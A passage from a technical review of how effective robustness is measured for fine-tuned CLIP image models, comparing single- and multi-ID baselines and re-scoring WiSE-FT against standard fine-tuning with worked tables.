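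Fang and colleagues used ImageNet as the only ID test set and ImageNet models as the baseline, so their claim that YFCC models are more robust than ImageNet models depends on the choice of ID set and is subject to the reversal that Shi and colleagues found. Their finding that language adds little still holds, because it rests on comparisons between models trained on the same pictures. A CLIP model and a classifier trained on the same ImageNet pictures are equally well matched to the ImageNet test set, so single-ID evaluation is fair to both.

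The two papers, which share an author (Ludwig Schmidt), agree on more than it seems. Fang and colleagues concluded that a CLIP model does better under shift than an ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy because of its training data. Shi and colleagues found that most of the CLIP models they tested did no better than their accuracies on both training distributions would predict. These findings are compatible, because if the data cause the whole difference, controlling for accuracy on those data should remove most of it. The remaining dispute is whether an advantage that comes from the data should count as robustness.

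In their abstract, Shi and colleagues say only that multi-ID evaluation "may also explain" CLIP's apparent gains. In their conclusion, they go further and deny that zero-shot CLIP models have better effective robustness than standard classifiers. That is true under their definition and for most of the models they tested, but it does not imply that web data bring no benefit on sketches or paintings.

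Nguyen and colleagues give the best defence of using ImageNet alone. They argue that it is unclear what "in-distribution" means for a model trained on general web data, so they treat ImageNet as a reference distribution and ask how well accuracy carries over from it to a related test set. An ideal model would do equally well on both, since human labellers have no trouble with the shift. On this view, the results reverse because changing the ID set changes the question being asked.

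I find this defence mostly convincing as a definition, but it limits what one can conclude.

A high ρ on one pair of test sets doesn't show that a model is robust in general. Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP on six web sources and measured ρ against ImageNet each time. All six sources gave the same trend on ImageNet-V2, but ρ was highest on ImageNet-Sketch for models trained on pictures from the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and highest on ObjectNet for models trained on images posted on Reddit. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) also found that CLIP models with different training data followed distinct trends, and that no source was always better.

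Researchers have not settled on one kind of evaluation since. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) still defines effective robustness with a single standard test set. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite Shi and colleagues in saying that the trend depends on the pretraining data and the reference distribution.

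Multi-ID evaluation also requires knowing what data each model was trained on and having test images from the same source. OpenAI has kept CLIP's training data private, so outside researchers can't build a matching ID test set for the original CLIP models, which Wortsman and colleagues and many later papers fine-tune.

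## How does the choice of baseline models change the score?

Most papers on fine-tuning CLIP keep ImageNet as the ID set, but this leaves open the choice of baseline models. Researchers have fitted the trend to ImageNet classifiers, to fully fine-tuned language models, and to networks that learned a task from a few labelled images per class, and ρ means something slightly different in each case.

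The choice of baseline models sets the zero point of the score. Suppose two groups of models cover the same range of ID accuracy, but one group's OOD accuracy is 10 points higher at every level of ID accuracy. If a researcher fits one line to 90 models from the lower group and 10 from the upper, the lower group gets a ρ of about −1 and the upper group about +9. With 50 models from each, the values are about −5 and +5. The groups are still 10 points apart, but the lower group now looks fragile rather than ordinary.

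### When the line cancels out

The earlier formula for how a method changes a model's ρ applies to any two models f and g:

ρ(f) − ρ(g) = [acc_OOD(f) − acc_OOD(g)] − [β(acc_ID(f)) − β(acc_ID(g))].

The difference in OOD accuracy is a plain measurement, and no baseline can alter it. The baseline matters only through the amount by which β rises between the two ID accuracies. That amount is zero at equal ID accuracy. Otherwise the result depends on how steep the trend is between the two. For a line with slope w on the logit scale, the steepness in accuracy points is

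dβ/dx = w · β(1 − β) / (x(1 − x)),

where x is the ID accuracy. The intercept b mostly moves all the scores up or down together, and has only a small effect on the differences.

This can reverse a ranking. The table shows scores for two invented models, X and Y, against two invented lines, with accuracies in per cent.

| Model | ID | OOD | Predicted, slope 1.0 and intercept −0.7 | ρ | Predicted, slope 0.5 and intercept 0 | ρ |
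|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 70 | 66.5 | +3.5 | 66.7 | +3.3 |
| Y | 86 | 75 | 75.3 | −0.3 | 71.3 | +3.7 |

The two lines predict nearly the same accuracy under shift for X. For Y, which has 86% ID accuracy, the steep line predicts 8.8 points more than for X, and the shallow line predicts 4.6 points more. Y is actually 5 points more accurate than X under shift, so X has the higher ρ on the steep line and Y has the higher ρ on the shallow one.

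### WiSE-FT against two very different baselines

The same arithmetic shows which published comparisons depend on the baseline. Wortsman and colleagues' results for their largest CLIP model include zero-shot, standard fine-tuned, and WiSE-FT versions, all of which can be scored against two baseline lines that lie far apart.

*Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) fits its baseline line to networks pretrained on ImageNet alone. For the mean of the five usual shifts, the line has slope 0.825 and intercept −1.609.

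The other line represents zero-shot models. Pham and colleagues plotted their BASIC models, CLIP and ALIGN alongside 200 ImageNet models from Taori and colleagues, and fitted a separate logistic curve to the zero-shot models, which lie well above the rest. A straight line on the logit scale through the best CLIP model and the largest BASIC model roughly matches that curve, with slope 1.01 and intercept −0.14.

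| Model | ImageNet | Mean of five shifts | ρ, ImageNet-pretrained baseline | ρ, zero-shot baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 | +38.7 | −0.8 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | +28.3 | −8.4 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 | +21.0 | −16.0 |

Standard fine-tuning leaves the model 21 points above one line and 16 points below the other. Whether the fine-tuned model counts as robust therefore depends entirely on the comparison group. (The zero-shot model's score of about zero in the last column is no surprise, since that line passes through nearly the same model.)

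The choice of baseline hardly changes WiSE-FT's lead in ρ over standard fine-tuning, which is 7.2 points on one baseline and 7.6 on the other, because the two models are only 0.6 points apart on ImageNet. The choice matters much more when WiSE-FT is compared with the zero-shot model, which is 10.2 points lower on ImageNet. The zero-shot model's lead in ρ over WiSE-FT is 10.4 points on one baseline and 7.6 on the other. The claim that WiSE-FT is more robust than standard fine-tuning therefore holds on both baselines, but how much effective robustness it gives up relative to the zero-shot model depends on which baseline is used.

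Two lines fitted to largely the same models can give different gains in ρ when the models being compared are far apart in accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, WiSE-FT's ρ is 2.0 points above that of standard fine-tuning with Recht and colleagues' line, which uses plain accuracy, and 1.9 points above it with the logit line from *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. The zero-shot model's ρ is 2.3 points above WiSE-FT's with the first line and 4.0 points above it with the second.

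### Which ImageNet models to include

Taori and colleagues left models with extra training data out of their baseline, so any benefit from extra data shows up in ρ. If they had included many such models, the fitted line would have moved towards them and the benefit would have looked smaller.

Andreassen and colleagues started from the results that Recht and colleagues had published for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and added several low-accuracy models from scikit-learn, a library of mostly simple learning methods. They needed the line to extend to low accuracies because they scored models from the first epoch of fine-tuning. Over that wide range, the choice of scale also affects how well the line fits. On ImageNet-V2, r² was 0.984 in plain accuracy, 0.995 on the probit scale and 0.996 on the logit scale.

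Weak models strongly affect the slope of the fitted line. On the logit scale, AlexNet's ImageNet accuracy of 56.5% becomes 0.26, and the 82.9% of the most accurate model in Recht and colleagues' study becomes 1.58. Adding a model with 10% accuracy, which becomes −2.20, would nearly triple the range. In a least-squares fit, a few points that far out can change the predictions for all the other models. This does no harm if weak and strong models follow the same trend, as Miller and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 even for nearest-neighbour classifiers. If they don't, the predictions for accurate models will partly reflect how very inaccurate ones behave.

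### Fine-tuned models as the baseline

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) measured the effective robustness of over 350 language models that answer questions about a passage of text. The ID data was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The OOD data was 15 other datasets, with passages from sources such as product reviews, news stories and medical articles. The score was F1, which measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one.

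The question-answering study fitted the trend to fully fine-tuned models, which had all their weights updated on SQuAD and a new output layer to mark where the answer begins and ends. Standard fine-tuning therefore has an average ρ of about zero by construction, so we can't tell from a ρ of zero in this study whether fine-tuning destroyed any robustness. The fall in CLIP's ρ on ImageNet-V2 to about zero after adaptation to ImageNet was an empirical finding, because that trend was fitted to other models.

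Any loss must instead appear as a positive ρ for models without fine-tuning. Awadalla and colleagues did find that zero-shot models lay well above the trend, as did models using in-context learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples and the weights don't change. For models fine-tuned on only a few examples, ρ fell as the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

The size of these advantages depends on the slope of β. The best fine-tuned model and the best in-context model had similar OOD scores, but the fine-tuned one scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. Because their OOD scores were so close, the difference in their ρ is approximately the rise in β across that SQuAD gap. Fitting β to a different set of fine-tuned models with a flatter trend would shrink the in-context model's advantage, even though neither model had changed.

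This baseline is useful for judging robust fine-tuning because a positive ρ means that a method did better under shift than ordinary fine-tuning does at the same ID score, which is usually what its users want to know. Awadalla and colleagues saw no noticeable gain on this measure from RXF and FreeLB, two methods designed to improve robustness, or from methods such as LoRA that train only a small number of weights. Architecture also made no difference, and size made little difference for BERT and GPT-2.

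Fine-tuned models that learned to write out the answer as text were more robust than those given a new output layer. A baseline that pooled both kinds would have put zero effective robustness somewhere between the two.

### Baselines for few labels, wildlife and tumours

Singh and colleagues asked whether robust fine-tuning methods still help when labelled data are scarce. Their baseline models had pretrained on ImageNet, mostly by self-supervision, which means learning from the images without labels. For ImageNet they trained classifiers on these networks with 1, 2, 5 or about 13 labelled images per class, and added two networks that used the full training set. They did the same with subsets of two datasets from the WILDS benchmark, the wildlife photographs and the tissue samples of Camelyon17, and there they also included networks that had pretrained with labels. The fits differ greatly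 in slope and quality:

| ID data | Slope | Intercept | r² | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (mean of five shifts) | 0.825 | −1.609 | 0.94 | 1.75 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.850 | −0.496 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.325 | 0.665 | 0.50 | 3.44 |

They kept CLIP out of the baseline because it is unclear which data are in-distribution for it, and treated it as an intervention in its own right. As a result, the scores of CLIP-based methods combine the effect of CLIP's pretraining with the effect of the fine-tuning method. On ImageNet, LP-FT with CLIP has a ρ of +19.6 and WiSE-FT with CLIP has +22.2. The line predicts the same OOD accuracy of 40.7% for both, so only the difference of 2.6 points can reflect the choice of fine-tuning method. (Even that compares numbers from two different papers.)

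Relative robustness has a similar problem in this study. Singh and colleagues compute τ for every method against one reference network, MSN, which was pretrained on ImageNet. The τ of +16.4 for WiSE-FT with CLIP therefore compares CLIP with WiSE-FT to MSN, not to CLIP without WiSE-FT. When they switched the reference to DINO, another ImageNet network, τ fell to +15.2. On the wildlife photographs, the same switch reduced τ from +4.8 to +1.8.

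The choice between pretrained models and models trained from scratch also matters on the wildlife photographs, where the two follow different lines. ρ includes the benefit or harm of pretraining when it is measured against a line for models trained from scratch. An ordinary pretrained model has a ρ of about zero against the line that Singh and colleagues fitted, so any difference from zero is due to the method or to pretraining on other data. Both lines are valid, but scores measured against one can't be compared with scores measured against the other.

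On Camelyon17, where half of the variation remains unexplained, Singh and colleagues advise giving priority to τ because it doesn't need a line. They also count an improvement as significant if the method has a positive τ and lies at least one residual standard deviation above the line on the logit scale. They rightly call this criterion mild. If the baseline models scatter normally around the line, about one in six would lie that far above it without any special robustness.

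WiSE-FT with CLIP passes on Camelyon17 with a ρ of +2.9. At its ID accuracy of 99.5%, the rule's threshold is only 1.9 points, because a fixed distance on the logit scale corresponds to fewer accuracy points near 100%. Despite the name, this model involves no averaging. Singh and colleagues chose α by ID accuracy, and the best value was 1, which is the fine-tuned model itself. With α = 0.5, OOD accuracy fell from 94.3% to 70.6%.

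### One trend for each pair of datasets

These three lines show that a trend from one dataset cannot be used for another. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) tested this on a much larger scale in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, using nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet and data from 36 datasets. They then compared ID with OOD accuracy for each of the 172 pairs of ID and OOD data this gave.

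Only some dataset pairs showed a clear rising line. In others, the points formed a vertical band, a flat row close to zero accuracy, or a cloud with no trend. Wenzel and colleagues conclude that the relation depends largely on the dataset, although ID accuracy was the best single predictor of OOD accuracy that they found.

The usual reading of effective robustness holds only if the baseline models form a rising line when OOD accuracy is plotted against in-distribution accuracy. If they form a vertical band, the fitted slope depends on small chance variations in the sample. If they form a flat row, β is almost constant, so ρ is just OOD accuracy minus a fixed number and no longer adjusts for in-distribution accuracy. Anyone who applies effective robustness to a new transfer task therefore needs to fit and inspect a trend for that pair of datasets, with enough ordinary fine-tuned models to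 show its shape.

### Outside the range of the baseline models

A good fit is only evidence about the range of ID accuracy that the baseline models cover. Robust fine-tuning often produces models at the top of that range or beyond it. The standard error of a prediction from a straight line is

SE = s · √(1/n + (L − L̄)² / Σ(Lᵢ − L̄)²),

where n is the number of baseline models, Lᵢ are their ID accuracies on the logit scale, L̄ is the mean of these, L is the value for the model under test, and s is the standard deviation of the residuals. The error grows with the distance between L and L̄.

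For example, 30 baseline models might have ID accuracies centred on 60%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logit scale, and an s of 0.136, the value for the ImageNet line of Singh and colleagues. If the predicted OOD accuracy is near 50%, the standard error is then about 0.6 points for a model with 60% ID accuracy and 2.6 points for one with 92%. The formula assumes that the trend stays linear beyond the baseline models' accuracies, so the true uncertainty is larger.

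Zero-shot CLIP on Camelyon17 shows how misleading ρ can be. The task has two equally common classes, and CLIP scores 50.5% on the ID data and 51.6% on the OOD data, which is close to guessing. The line predicts 66.2% under shift, so CLIP gets a ρ of −14.6. This doesn't reflect a lack of robustness, since a coin toss would score 50% on both sets and have a ρ of −16.0. The line was probably far from any baseline model at that point, and its poor fit added to the error. With two classes, guessing corresponds to zero on both logit axes, so the line's intercept should be zero, but it is 0.665.

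The ImageNet line from the same study is poorly supported at the other end, where ID accuracy is high. Only two of its baseline models were trained on the full ImageNet training set. The rest were trained on at most about 13 images per class, and the two main self-supervised networks averaged 57% and 61% ID accuracy with that little data. CLIP models fine-tuned on all of ImageNet score above 80%, where the line depends heavily on the two baselines trained on the full set.

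Pham and colleagues extrapolated their curve for zero-shot models beyond their most accurate model, which scores 85.7% on ImageNet. The curve meets the line of equal ID and OOD accuracy at about 91%, so they predict that a zero-shot model with 91% ImageNet accuracy would be ideally robust. The rough line through the best CLIP model and the largest BASIC model predicts 89.9% accuracy under shift at the same point, and it doesn't reach equal ID and OOD accuracy at any ImageNet accuracy that matters in practice. The two predictions differ by about a point, but only the first implies that the robustness problem disappears.

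### Adding mixed models, and ranking similar ones

Shi and colleagues tested how much their multi-ID baseline depends on its mixed models, which are trained on two datasets at once. For the comparison between ImageNet and LAION, they refitted the plane without these models and used it to predict their accuracy. The mean absolute error for the mixed models rose from 1.5 to 2.9 points on ObjectNet, from 2.0 to 2.6 on ImageNet-Sketch and from 1.2 to 1.6 on ImageNet-R, and it hardly changed on ImageNet-V2. Some increase is inevitable because least squares fits the models it includes better than those it leaves out. Shi and colleagues consider the differences small, and their main result doesn't seem to depend on the mixed models. But the error of 2.9 points on ObjectNet is larger than the LAION models' multi-ID ρ of +1.8 there, so values of that size are weak evidence of effective robustness.

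They also checked whether single-ID and multi-ID evaluation rank models from the same training data in the same order. They measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if both methods order every pair of models the same way, 0 if they do so for half of the pairs, and −1 if they do so for none. (Its usual symbol, τ, also denotes relative robustness, but the two are unrelated.) For single-ID evaluation, the ID test set for each group of models came from that group's training distribution.

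| Models | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, in the YFCC comparison | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| YFCC | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, in the LAION comparison | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| LAION | −0.49 | 0.65 | −0.27 | 0.65 |

For the 14 LAION models, a correlation of −0.49 on ImageNet-V2 means that the two methods ordered 68 of the 91 pairs of models differently. These reversals are less worrying because the models barely differ in robustness. Their multi-ID ρ on ImageNet-V2 has a standard deviation of just 0.6 points.

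A small change in the baseline's slope could explain the reversal. The LAION models differ mainly in how much of the dataset they trained on, so their accuracies are spread along a trend. A slightly steeper baseline lowers the ρ of every strong model relative to every weak one, which can reverse most of the ranking. When all the models trained on the same data, Shi and colleagues recommend multi-ID evaluation only as a supplement. The same caution applies to fine-tuning methods whose ρ differs by a few tenths of a point, unless their ID accuracies are nearly equal.

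## How much of the reported gain survives a different baseline?

If WiSE-FT and standard fine-tuning reach the same ImageNet accuracy, any line that predicts from ImageNet accuracy alone gives both models the same prediction, so the choice of line doesn't affect WiSE-FT's lead in ρ. The lead can change if the prediction also uses accuracy on pretraining data, because models with equal ImageNet accuracy can differ there. Shi and colleagues scored both methods this way in 2023, and between a quarter and a half of WiSE-FT's lead remained.

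They pretrained CLIP models on YFCC or LAION, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet for 50,000 steps with learning rates of 3·10⁻⁵ and 1·10⁻⁴. For WiSE-FT, they used α = 0.5. They fitted the baselines without any of these models. The table shows mean ρ over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, in percentage points. The leads are differences calculated from the published scores.

| Pretraining data | Method | ρ, single-ID | ρ, multi-ID |
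|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | Standard fine-tuning | −1.29 | +2.01 |
| LAION | WiSE-FT | +8.29 | +4.68 |
| LAION | *Lead of WiSE-FT* | 9.58 | 2.67 |
| YFCC | Standard fine-tuning | −0.99 | −0.25 |
| YFCC | WiSE-FT | +3.30 | +1.63 |
| YFCC | *Lead of WiSE-FT* | 4.29 | 1.88 |

The lead shrinks by 72% for the LAION models and by 56% for the YFCC models. The same subtraction for each OOD test set gives these leads:

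| OOD test set | LAION, single-ID | LAION, multi-ID | YFCC, single-ID | YFCC, multi-ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.84 | 0.30 | 1.81 | 0.28 |
| ImageNet-R | 17.53 | 5.13 | 6.54 | 3.58 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 13.37 | 2.71 | 3.27 | 1.25 |
| ObjectNet | 5.59 | 2.57 | 5.54 | 2.43 |

WiSE-FT stays ahead in all eight comparisons, but on ImageNet-V2 its multi-ID lead is at most 30 of the 10,000 images. Its single-ID leads on that test set are close to the 1.9 points calculated earlier for the largest CLIP model, although that calculation used a different line and a much stronger model.

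Measured in percentage points, the LAION models lose most of their lead on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where artwork in the pretraining data seems to matter most. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* reports that when a CLIP model was trained only on LAION's natural images, its ρ was much closer to an ImageNet model's than when it was trained on LAION's renditions. A fine-tuned LAION model therefore has more knowledge of artwork to lose, and its accuracy on LAION probably indicates how much of that knowledge remains.

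### Only the predictions changed

Each model's OOD accuracy is the same in both evaluations, so ρ changes only because the predicted accuracy does. For the LAION models, adding the second ID accuracy raised the average prediction by 3.6 points for WiSE-FT and lowered it by 3.3 points for standard fine-tuning, so WiSE-FT's lead in ρ shrank by 6.9 points. For the YFCC models, the prediction rose by 1.7 points for WiSE-FT and fell by 0.7 points for standard fine-tuning.

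The likely reason is that WiSE-FT keeps more of the model's accuracy on images like those it saw in pretraining. Suppose two models both score 70% on ImageNet. The standard fine-tuned model scores 40% on the LAION test set and 40% under shift, and the WiSE-FT model scores 55% and 52%. With ImageNet as the only ID set, WiSE-FT leads by 12 points. A plane with slopes of 0.4 for ImageNet accuracy and 0.6 for LAION accuracy, and an intercept of −0.4, predicts 42.4% for the standard model and 51.5% for WiSE-FT. The lead in ρ is then only about 3 points, although WiSE-FT still gets 12 more images in every 100 right. (All these numbers are invented.)

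This explanation is an inference, because Shi and colleagues don't report the fine-tuned models' accuracy on the YFCC and LAION test sets, but the results for their baseline models are consistent with it. Adding LAION accuracy to the regression lowered the average prediction by 5.0 points for models trained only on ImageNet, but raised it by 3.2 points for models trained on mixtures of ImageNet and LAION and by 6.0 points for models trained only on LAION. So the regression treats a standard fine-tuned model more like an ImageNet model, and a WiSE-FT model more like one trained on both datasets. The sizes of these changes also depend on the models' accuracy, so the directions are more informative than the exact values.

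Other tasks also provide indirect evidence. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 on one dataset, then fitted new final layers for five other tasks, such as recognising textures and traffic signs. They compared the resulting accuracy with that obtained using the original network's features. Standard fine-tuning on satellite images lowered mean accuracy on the five tasks by 5.6 points. Averaging the weights as in WiSE-FT reduced the drop to 1.2 points. After fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers, the drop was 11.0 points without averaging and 7.2 with it. The experiment doesn't measure accuracy on CLIP's pretraining data, and they tuned the mixing coefficient for each task, but it does show that weight averaging can preserve abilities that fine-tuning would otherwise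 damage.

### Does standard fine-tuning still reduce ρ?

Adding the second ID accuracy also reverses the measured effect of standard fine-tuning on ImageNet-V2. For the LAION models, the average single-ID ρ fell from +1.4 before fine-tuning to −0.1 after it, while the average multi-ID ρ rose from about zero to +0.5. The YFCC models show the same pattern, with single-ID ρ falling from +1.7 to +0.2 and multi-ID ρ rising from −0.2 to +0.8.

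These averages don't follow the same models through fine-tuning, because the zero-shot groups include models trained on as little as 5% of the data. That could distort the single-ID comparison considerably, but it matters less for multi-ID evaluation, where the zero-shot models barely differ on ImageNet-V2. The results therefore support the suspicion that much of the decline in ρ on ImageNet-V2 occurs because fine-tuning makes ImageNet in-distribution, not because the model forgets.

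Results on the other test sets are mixed. For LAION models on ObjectNet, multi-ID ρ fell from +1.8 to −2.3, so fine-tuning still appears harmful there. On ImageNet-Sketch, it rose from −1.1 to +7.5, which is surprising because fine-tuning usually lowers accuracy on sketches.

One possible cause is that the labels of the LAION test images come from captions, which are also what zero-shot CLIP learned from. A model fine-tuned on ImageNet has learned the judgements of human annotators and may disagree with the captions more often without having become worse at recognising objects. Its LAION accuracy would then be too low, and so would its predicted accuracy on sketches. If this affects standard fine-tuning more than WiSE-FT, the multi-ID evaluation understates WiSE-FT's lead. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and the plane may instead fit fine-tuned models badly.

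### How reliable are the new scores?

The fine-tuned models had trained first on LAION and then on ImageNet, but none of the baseline models had. Adding the second ID accuracy greatly improved the prediction for zero-shot OpenCLIP models. For the standard fine-tuned LAION models, however, it reduced the overall mean absolute error only from 3.6 to 3.3 points, and it raised the error on ImageNet-Sketch from 4.8 to 7.5.

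Zero-shot models left out of the fit give some idea of how far off the plane can be. On ImageNet-R, OpenCLIP has a multi-ID ρ of +7.5 without any fine-tuning, almost the same as the +7.4 of WiSE-FT with LAION. An error of this size would exceed the average leads of 2.7 and 1.9 points that WiSE-FT retains. Subtracting the score of standard fine-tuning probably cancels some of the error, but not all of it, because the two methods produce models at different points on the plane.

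The single-ID leads are uncertain too. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the single-ID lines for the LAION comparison fit the baseline models poorly. The slopes of these lines would not matter if WiSE-FT and standard fine-tuning had the same ImageNet accuracy, but the published results give only ρ and the errors, not those accuracies. Averaging with a weak zero-shot model may well lower ImageNet accuracy, in which case part of the 17.5-point lead on ImageNet-R would come from a lower predicted accuracy. It is clearer that the lead shrinks than exactly how much of it remains.

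The choice of learning rate may matter as much as the choice of method. Across the standard fine-tuned LAION models, multi-ID ρ on ImageNet-Sketch has a standard deviation of 3.3 points, which is more than WiSE-FT's 2.7-point lead. The WiSE-FT models vary by only 0.5 points. Two learning rates are too few to show how WiSE-FT would compare with a well-tuned run of standard fine-tuning.

The test also used only one value of α, 0.5. *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (Zhu, Cui and Zhang, 2024) found that ensembles of zero-shot and fine-tuned models reach their best ID and OOD accuracy at different mixing coefficients, so an ensemble tuned for one is noticeably below its best on the other. A full curve over α would show whether the multi-ID lead at 0.5 is typical. The re-scored models are ResNets trained on about 15 million image-text pairs, compared with 400 million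 for OpenAI's CLIP, so their curve might differ from that of the much stronger models on which Wortsman and colleagues based their default.

Shi and colleagues also left out ImageNet-A because of its unusual trend. Standard fine-tuning greatly reduces CLIP's accuracy on that test set, so the four-set average omits one of the shifts where robust fine-tuning could preserve the most accuracy.

Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about WiSE-FT because they consider it unclear what counts as the training distribution of a model with averaged weights. They raise the same problem for model soups, which average the weights of several fine-tuned models. The problem seems less serious for WiSE-FT than for SLIP, since averaging weights introduces no new images, and test sets for LAION and ImageNet together cover everything the model was trained on. No one has yet tested whether models with averaged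 weights should lie on the same plane as models trained in the usual way.

### What a smaller lead means in practice

Re-scoring against a different baseline doesn't change how many sketches a model classifies correctly, so accuracy is the relevant comparison for someone who needs a sketch classifier. For the largest CLIP model, WiSE-FT was more accurate than standard fine-tuning both under distribution shift and on ImageNet, which is a good reason to use it whether or not accuracy on web images could have predicted the gain.

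The re-scoring is more useful for explaining where the gain comes from. If the inference about pretraining accuracy is right, WiSE-FT helps mostly by preserving what the model learned in pretraining. That is the purpose of robust fine-tuning, so the part of the lead that multi-ID evaluation removes would not be spurious.

The original argument for multi-ID evaluation is also weaker here, because a WiSE-FT model and the fine-tuned model used to make it share the same pretraining and fine-tuning data. Comparing the two at equal ImageNet accuracy therefore avoids the unfairness of comparing ImageNet classifiers with zero-shot CLIP.

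The multi-ID result limits the claim that averaging weights makes a model robust beyond keeping its accuracy on both training distributions. The evidence for that claim is a lead of 2 to 3 points over a baseline whose predictions can be off by more than that. The result also suggests that other methods could achieve much of the same benefit if they preserved as much accuracy on pretraining data.

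If most of the benefit comes from knowledge gained in pretraining, WiSE-FT should help little when that knowledge is irrelevant to the task. For example, on the tissue samples of Camelyon17, zero-shot CLIP was close to guessing, and averaging its weights with the fine-tuned model's at α = 0.5 produced a much worse model than fine-tuning alone.

### Other methods since 2023

No study published by October 2026 appears to have re-scored any other robust fine-tuning method with several ID test sets. The methods without such scores include FLYP, LP-FT and the newer ones that *TRACER* (2026) lists, such as DaWin and Model Stock. Model Stock averages a few models that have changed little in fine-tuning. DaWin would be especially awkward to evaluate this way because it chooses a different mixing coefficient for every image, so in effect it uses a different network for each one.

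LDIFS, Mukhoti and colleagues' penalty on changes in the network's features, resembles the plain penalty on embeddings that Morelli and colleagues tested in 2026. After fine-tuning on house numbers, the mean loss on the five other tasks was 0.6 points with LDIFS and 7.2 with WiSE-FT. If such penalties preserve accuracy on pretraining data as well as they do on those tasks, multi-ID evaluation would raise their predicted OOD accuracy too, and their leads over standard fine-tuning would probably shrink.

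Most later comparisons still use a single ID accuracy. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) measures the ρ of fully fine-tuned models against a line fitted to models trained from scratch on the same task. Pretrained models had very little ρ on ImageNet-V2, but some had substantial ρ on ImageNet-Sketch. This baseline shows how much robustness pretraining adds for a given target dataset, but it does not show how much of that gain could be predicted from accuracy on the pretraining data.

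*The Geometry of Robustness* also uses ImageNet as its only ID set. It tests TPGM, a method that pulls the fine-tuned weights back towards the original ones. Compared with standard fine-tuning, TPGM is 0.7 points lower on ImageNet but 1.0 point higher on the paper's mixed OOD average, which includes the eight datasets with other classes. Retained knowledge directly raises a method's score in such an average. In multi-ID evaluation, retained accuracy on pretraining data raises the predicted OOD accuracy that the method has to beat.

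The closest thing to a broader re-test avoids baselines altogether. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, the study behind the ImageNet-RIB benchmark, fine-tuned each model on one of eight shifted versions of ImageNet and tested it on the other seven. They repeated this for every version and averaged τ, the change in accuracy compared with the pretrained model. These are some of their results for models that started with a zero-shot classifier:

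| Model | Pretraining data | Mean τ, standard fine-tuning | Mean τ, WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's private data | −31.2 | −14.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | −37.4 | −23.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-100M | −7.3 | +1.7 |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC-15M | −2.6 | −3.4 |
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI's private data | −24.1 | −29.1 |

WiSE-FT did better than standard fine-tuning for 10 of the 13 models, often by a wide margin, but worse for all three ResNet-50 models. One of those three was pretrained on YFCC-15M. Shi and colleagues also re-scored YFCC models, and WiSE-FT was ahead for those in both evaluations. A change of baseline can't explain the disagreement, because τ doesn't use a baseline. The fine-tuning data are a more plausible reason. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet's training set, while most of the sets in this benchmark are far smaller. Hwang and colleagues found that small fine-tuning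 sets damage CLIP models more.

The size of the losses also depends heavily on the training settings. When a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B and then ImageNet was fine-tuned in the standard way, it lost an average of 38.1 points under the original settings, but only 4.8 with a different optimiser and a much lower learning rate. WiSE-FT lost 21.6 points under the original settings, so changing the settings helped this model more than averaging its weights did.

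## What can effective robustness not tell us about a fine-tuning method?

Even with a perfectly fitted baseline, effective robustness can't show whether the OOD test sets are unfamiliar to the model. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are OOD for a network trained on ImageNet, which contains few paintings or drawings, but such images are much more common in the web data CLIP learned from.

### Are the test sets new to CLIP?

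*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found near-copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch test images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP also did better on sketches that resembled its training images, correctly classifying 69% of those with a near-copy in LAION-400M but only 35% of those with no close counterpart.

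To measure how much this resemblance matters, they retrained CLIP without the similar images. They started from about 200 million LAION images and added ImageNet's training images, with the class names as captions. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, using another CLIP model's embeddings to measure similarity. They then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that training image was. By this measure, the remaining data were no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. The table shows accuracies in per cent for ViT-B/32 models trained from scratch.

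| LAION images removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Those similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Those similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Those similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

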